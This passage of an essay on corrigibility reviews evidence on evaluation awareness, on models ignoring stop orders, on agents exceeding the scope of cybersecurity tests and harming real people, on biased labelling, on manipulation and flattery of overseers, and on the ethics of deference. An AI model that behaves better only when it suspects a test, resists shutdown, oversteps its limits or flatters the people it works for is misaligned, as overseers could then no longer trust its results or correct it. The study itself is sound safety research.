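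### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters most when test results are good, because a model that obeys stop orders only when it suspects a test will appear more obedient than it is.

Suppose a model ignores 0.1% of stop orders when it recognises a test and 10% otherwise, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will measure a failure rate of about 2%. If a later version recognises 96% of them, the measured rate falls to about 0.5%. The model would seem about four times safer, but it would still ignore 10% of stop orders in real use.

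Models have become better at this. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

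A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's more direct measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2, and a judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this awareness made those choices. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount the model's good behaviour.

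Researchers also cannot rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of test awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in that study. But in AISI's own testing, it correctly identified tests 80% of the time and disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The model may also avoid shortcuts when it isn't being tested, but its silence about being in a test does not confirm this.

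Written reasoning is becoming less informative too. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about 6 minutes, as 凤凰网 reports. A model that can do this could also consider, without leaving a written trace, whether it is being tested.

ShutdownMod had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The transcripts built on real conversations averaged 0.79, about the same as reference transcripts from real use (0.81), while the benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 and 0.98. Four of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, never ignored a stop request in the transcripts built on real conversations. This is the best evidence that some current models stop when told to, but it is not conclusive, because the tested models may be better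 at spotting a test than the two judge models were.

Awareness can also make behaviour worse. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents had exceeded the scope of its cybersecurity tests and affected real people, in nine of 43 runs for Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated replications to test whether the model acted this way because it thought it was in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people affected were part of the test. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its claim about a simulation therefore looks more like an excuse than an honest mistake, and the researchers recommend counting such behaviour as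 a failure even when the model mentions a simulation.

Test awareness may have a smaller effect on self-preservation. A separate web page, also called *Evaluation Awareness*, summarises an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Mythos Preview. The model became more willing to help with misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and depends on how completely the researchers suppressed the awareness.

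### Failures that need a lasting goal

Shutting a model down after it finishes its task would help separate the two kinds of motive. Suppose the practice manager shuts the dental assistant down once it has filled the appointment book. An assistant motivated only by that task would have no reason to resist, so any resistance would have to come from a motive that outlasts the task. In the experiments with maths problems, forbidden shortcuts and stop orders, the corrections all interrupted unfinished work, and strong pursuit of that work is enough to explain nearly all the failures.

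It may also explain the incident in AISI's cybersecurity tests. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares the agents to older systems that found unexpected shortcuts: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, takes the incident more seriously, because agents from several developers repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful. The two views are compatible, because an agent with no agenda of its own can still override its principal's limits. This behaviour seems hard to train out.

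Even without long-term goals, an agent can resist a shutdown in the middle of a job and break rules that keep it from finishing, which counts against the simplest form of the optimistic view. A model that used its abilities more fully, and so scored higher on Everitt and colleagues' measure, might be worse in both respects unless its training also taught it when to stop. But such failures respond to ordinary measures, such as a clear order of priority, a signature that proves who is asking, or an approved way to report that a job is stuck.

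The false labels are harder to explain by the task, which was to label accurately. Those models acted as if they cared what future models would be like. A habit of defending refusals would not explain why the errors nearly disappeared when the stated consequence was reversed. Still, each label came from a single call with no memory of the others, so no model was carrying out a long plan. Even without such a plan, if a developer used one of these models to judge 10,000 transcripts, the same preference would influence every label and could distort the training much as a deliberate plan would.

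A few failures do require a lasting goal, such as behaving well for months while waiting for a chance to escape oversight, or weakening a principal's control a little in each of many unrelated jobs. These experiments had almost no chance of detecting such failures, because their jobs were short and ShutdownMod recorded only how a model responded to one request. Biyani and colleagues suggest running their tests on models deliberately trained to have hidden goals, which would at least show whether the method can detect those goals.

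There is also no clear trend as models become more capable. The three most capable of the thirteen models in the maths experiment resisted most, but GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 had some of the lowest failure rates in ShutdownMod when they could check signatures. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Anthropic models behaved better than Mythos 5 in investigations of the incident in AISI's tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

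More capable agents will also face different conflicts. They should get stuck less often, and getting stuck was the situation that produced the most shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. When they do get stuck, they will find more ways around a rule, including some that nobody thought to forbid. They will also do longer jobs, so a stop order will leave more work unfinished.

A model with a perfect score could still fail on jobs much like those in the test. The four models that ignored no requests in the real conversations each answered 3,000, but those requests came from only 50 sessions. If a model would ignore a stop request in 5% of such sessions, a random sample of 50 would include none of those failures about 8% of the time.

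## Failures that remain when the AI accepts correction

Even if an AI passed every such test and never resisted correction, its principal might correct it too late, or never correct it because the AI had influenced her view of its work. She might also give it harmful orders, or disagree with someone who has equal authority over it. And if AIs ever matter morally, it may be wrong to build one that defers so willingly.

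### Correction that comes too late

A stop order protects people only if somebody gives it in time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, points out that agents take many steps between human checks, so errors can build up before anyone notices. Adding checks doesn't fully solve this, because people tire of approving steps and tend to trust a machine's output too readily.

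Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt work out what people need besides obedience in *Human Control*. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. It is obedient. If the person orders a shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with probability 1. This covers orders in situations where the person would not in fact have given one.
2. It ensures vigilance. With probability 1, the person orders a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a lower expected value for them than stopping it. This expected value depends on the information they have and on how the agent really behaves, which may differ from how they think it behaves.
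3. It is cautious. Shutting it down has an expected value of at least 0 for the person, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

Suppose the dental practice's AI assistant sends the manager a report every Monday, and she then decides whether to let it run that week. Half the weeks are good and worth 10 to her, and in the other half it double-books patients, which is worth −30. It always stops when she tells it to. But it may keep the appointment calendar in a format that other software reads badly or not at all, in which case she loses something by stopping it.

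| Reports | Cost of stopping | Conditions met | Good week | Bad week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheerful | 5 | Obedience only | 10 | −30 | −10 |
| Accurate | 40 | Obedience and vigilance | 10 | −30 | −10 |
| Accurate | 0 | All three | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the first case, the manager believes the reports and never stops the assistant, although she would have lost only 5 by stopping it every week. In the second, she knows when a bad week is coming but lets the assistant run, because it has made itself indispensable and losing the calendar would be worse than the double-bookings. The assistant's obedience helps her only in the third case.

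An agent that meets all three conditions leaves the person no worse off than neutral on average. Nayebi's guarantee for the agent with five ranked objectives depends on similar assumptions.

Carey and Everitt also give an example in which utility indifference fails. The agent obeys every shutdown order, but it first manipulates the person because doing so helps it with its task. The person then sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they would have wanted. Their average outcome is −1/4, worse than the 0 they would get by always shutting the agent down.

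The proposed remedy is to let an agent pursue its task only in ways that satisfy all three conditions. Carey and Everitt acknowledge a serious difficulty, which is that vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the person, and designers who could specify that fully could build an agent to pursue it directly. In practice, designers would need substitutes, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, having other AIs debate those plans, and penalising large or irreversible side effects. None of these ensures that the person always knows when to step in. Stopping an agent that runs something like an electricity network can itself be dangerous, so a proper shutdown would also have to hand control back in an orderly way.

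Weaker goals help with part of this. An assistant that doesn't care what happens next month has no reason to write cheerful reports to keep itself running, or to lock up the calendar. But the clinic can come to depend on the assistant without anyone planning it, for example if the receptionist who knew the old booking system leaves and nobody else learns it. The manager would still need to tell the assistant to report problems. She would also need a way to run the clinic without it, and to test that occasionally.

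### Advice and manipulation

Even a shutdown instructable agent can manipulate people. Carey and Everitt imagine one that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. The person gains overall, so they need not stop it even if they are vigilant. A rule against manipulation is hard to define because all advice influences the person who receives it.

*The limits of corrigibility* (Stuart Armstrong, 2018) describes a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his fortune among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photos go on top. Choosing them by the billionaire's own criteria seems fair, but he might say he cares only about kindness when the valet knows he also values flattery. The valet could respect what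 he says, choose photos with flattery in mind, or coax him into admitting that he values it. The billionaire might also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but be wrong about what he was like then. In that case, it is unclear which version of him the valet should keep in control.

Armstrong thinks an AI could learn to avoid recognisable manipulation techniques, such as threats, tricks and slanted information. But an AI that could talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation would not need them. Armstrong concludes that manipulation has to be judged by its outcome, comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with what they ideally would believe and value. That comparison requires an account of human values, which corrigibility was supposed to make unnecessary.

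In the comments, Christiano replied that one can instead look at what the AI is trying to achieve, and that he would ask it. If it said it was trying to get him to believe something, he would tell it not to influence him in ways he doesn't endorse. He argued that an AI hiding its aim would need more and more lies as he kept asking. Armstrong answered that the AI could mislead him with true statements, such as that it was helping him write his will. Shah also judged manipulation by motive. In his view, steering the billionaire towards charities' administrative costs is manipulative if the AI does it because those costs are easy for it to evaluate, but not if it does it because it has noticed that he is frugal.

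Another commenter, Wei Dai, gave a case that is harder for this view because the AI's motives are good. The AI openly offers to go through the arguments for and against a moral claim and answers every question honestly, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument. The user ends up believing something false, and no question would have revealed the problem. If the AI then defers to the user's current views, it is deferring to views it has changed. Dai feared that small errors of this kind could compound. Christiano agreed that corrigibility does not solve this problem, though he thought it less urgent. He also suggested that changes in work, schooling and family life over the past few centuries may have done more than AI will to change people's values in ways they don't endorse.

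One could test instead whether the person's preferences still affect the outcome. Suppose the manager asks the assistant which booking software to buy. If she would end up with the same product whether she cared most about price, privacy or ease of use, the assistant has probably overridden her preferences. But honest advice would also lead her to the same product if all the others lose patients' records, so someone still has to check whether the assistant had good reasons for any advice the test flags.

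An AI doesn't need lasting goals to mislead people. Suppose the manager believes that double-booking is working well and asks the assistant what it thinks. She rates an answer that agrees with her at 8 and an accurate but unwelcome one at 6. Training on her ratings favours agreement, even in an AI that cares only about its present reply. MONA would not prevent this, because flattery is rewarded immediately. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to avoid questions whose honest answers are unwelcome, which suggests that the problem is real. If the manager keeps hearing that all is well, she has no reason to correct anything.

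Armstrong offers partial remedies in *The limits of corrigibility*, including indifference, training an AI to give accurate and informative answers, and adversarial AIs that expose what the first one has hidden. Armstrong thinks these would at best turn manipulation into a random walk. That would still be a large improvement. If each of 100 conversations moves the manager's opinion by one unit, the total shift is 100 when every push is in the same direction, but typically about 10 when the directions are random.

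Weakening an AI's goals should have a similar effect on manipulation that serves a goal, because nothing would keep the AI pushing people in the same direction. Flattery is different because it consistently pushes people towards what they already think. Scoring the assistant's answers against the clinic's records would be a better remedy, but only for questions that can be settled from records.

### Malicious and divided principals

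Suppose the clinic's owner wants to bill insurers for treatments that never took place. With human staff, he needs the receptionist, the hygienist and the bookkeeper to go along. If each has an independent 30% chance of refusing, there is a 66% chance that at least one will. An AI that does all the paperwork and obeys every order removes this obstacle. The same change would matter far more in a government, where obedient AI could concentrate power by removing the need for soldiers and officials to cooperate.

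Shutdown instructability does not prevent this, because it counts only benefit to the person giving the orders. The assistant could meet all three conditions for the owner while defrauding the insurers. Carey and Everitt accept that designers must sometimes limit what users can make an AI do. They suggest that democratic control might be better, though a majority can also make inappropriate requests.

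*Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous*, a forum post, calls an AI that accepts any order "the ultimate force multiplier for the worst possible principal". It argues that a rule about refusing unethical orders makes corrigibility conditional. To apply the rule to a dictator, the AI would have to recognise illegitimate authority and judge when to refuse, and the post argues that an AI with such good judgement would already be fit to govern.

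But an AI can accept correction without obeying every order. The assistant can refuse to write a false invoice and still let the owner shut it down or retrain it. Refusing also takes much less judgement than governing. If the assistant mistakenly refuses to write a legitimate invoice, the owner writes it himself and remains in control. A mistake by an AI that governs could affect everyone and be hard to undo.

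Refusals, however, protect much less against the people who control an AI's training than against the people who use it, because anyone who can retrain the assistant can train it to stop refusing. A dishonest clinic owner would probably find this difficult, since retraining takes skill and usually the developer's help, but a dishonest developer would not. To stop the developer, the AI would have to resist retraining, and then it would no longer be corrigible.

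If an AI accepts retraining, people can update its refusals when they become outdated. This addresses much of the worry in *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* about AIs that defend obsolete rules.

Harms prefers to rely more on who the principals are and how they share control, and has proposed safeguards such as requiring consensus among them. Suppose two partners own the clinic and each has a 10% chance of wanting to defraud insurers. If the assistant acts only when both agree, the chance of fraud falls to 1%, provided their intentions are independent. Partners who share the profits may well be tempted together, so the real gain is probably smaller. Requiring consensus among the partners also gives patients and insurers no say.

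Requiring consensus gives the assistant a sensible response when the partners disagree. If one tells it to fill Thursday afternoon and the other tells it to clear the afternoon, it leaves the calendar alone and tells both partners about the conflict. If it followed the latest instruction instead, it would rebook patients after every message.

Either partner should be able to stop the assistant alone, because requiring consensus for a shutdown would let one partner keep a harmful assistant running. One of them could then halt the clinic's bookings out of spite, but that is tolerable if the assistant is safe to stop. Retraining should still require both partners to agree, because otherwise either one could remove the consensus rule.

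Weaker goals are useful when principals disagree. If one partner wants Thursday afternoon filled and the other is reluctant, an assistant determined to fill it might try to persuade the reluctant partner, whereas a weakly goal-directed one would wait. Weaker goals do little against a malicious principal, who supplies the goal himself and can keep renewing it.

### The ethics of a willing servant

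A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Nobody knows whether future AIs will have moral status, but if they do, making them willing to accept correction might wrong them, even though that willingness makes them safe to correct.

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers AIs that have moral status, are about as sophisticated as people and have no desires unrelated to serving us. Bales argues that creating them would impair their autonomy even if they enjoyed their work, could leave whenever they liked and never had to do anything immoral. One reason Bales gives is that such an AI wants to vacuum a room only because somebody else wants the room clean. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who devotes herself entirely to her husband, buying the clothes he prefers and inviting the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack self-respect,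 and the AI has even fewer desires of its own than she does.

The other part of the argument concerns where the desires come from. Everyone's desires have outside causes, so Bales has to explain why an AI's are objectionable. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises Beth, a relaxed graduate student, so that she becomes as hard-working as her colleague Ann. They now have much the same psychology, but only Ann seems autonomous. Bales thinks this is because the dean showed no respect for Beth's agency. He thinks people who create an AI as a tool for their own wishes show the same disrespect.

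Bales argues that creating a willing servant can be wrong even if the AI, which would not otherwise exist, has lost nothing, because an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. For example, it would be wrong for a couple to have a child in order to sell it into slavery, even if the child preferred that life to none. Bales concludes that there are strong moral reasons against creating willing servants, but allows that other considerations could outweigh them.

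An AI whose only goal is corrigibility comes close to the servant Bales describes. Bales accepts that an AI could serve people to some extent and remain autonomous if it also had a range of other desires, many of which it could give up or had developed itself. But the AI could resist correction to protect those desires. Harms wants to avoid this problem by giving the AI a single goal.

Bales sets aside AIs whose desires change during training, but a corrigible AI has to accept such changes whenever its principal wants them. If it had already formed desires of its own, retraining it would look a lot like what the dean did to Beth. Bradley and Saad (2025) make a broader argument in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, whose developers confine her, watch her and modify her goals to make her safe. Bradley and Saad think that aligning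 any AI that merits moral consideration could easily involve serious wrongs like these, and that developers should delay building such systems until they know how to avoid them.

Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, are especially worried about human-level AI that comes with a desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. An AI that accepts permanent shutdown for any reason, however trivial, might fit that description, though a reversible shutdown is less troubling.

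One reply is that deference could be temporary. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) proposes raising an AI somewhat as parents raise a child, with people gradually giving up control as it develops. This answers much of the objection. A six-year-old who has to obey her parents is not a servant, because their authority is for her own good and is meant to end. The comparison is weaker for a company that sells its AI's labour in the meantime, since the company then has its own reason to keep control for longer.

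Someone would also have to decide when the AI was ready. A fixed date might arrive before anyone knew whether the AI was safe. If its release depended on good behaviour, an AI with lasting goals would have a reason to behave well until then, whatever it meant to do afterwards. People could restore control after a mistake only if the AI let them, so they would do better to hand over control gradually, starting with decisions they could reverse.

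Weaker goals would make this handover safer, because an AI that did not care about its future would gain nothing by deceiving people to gain its freedom, but they would not clearly remove the moral objection. Bales applies much of the argument to AIs that simply want to fold laundry and have no wish to serve. Many philosophers also think that consciousness, or the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is enough for moral status, and an AI could have either without long-term goals.
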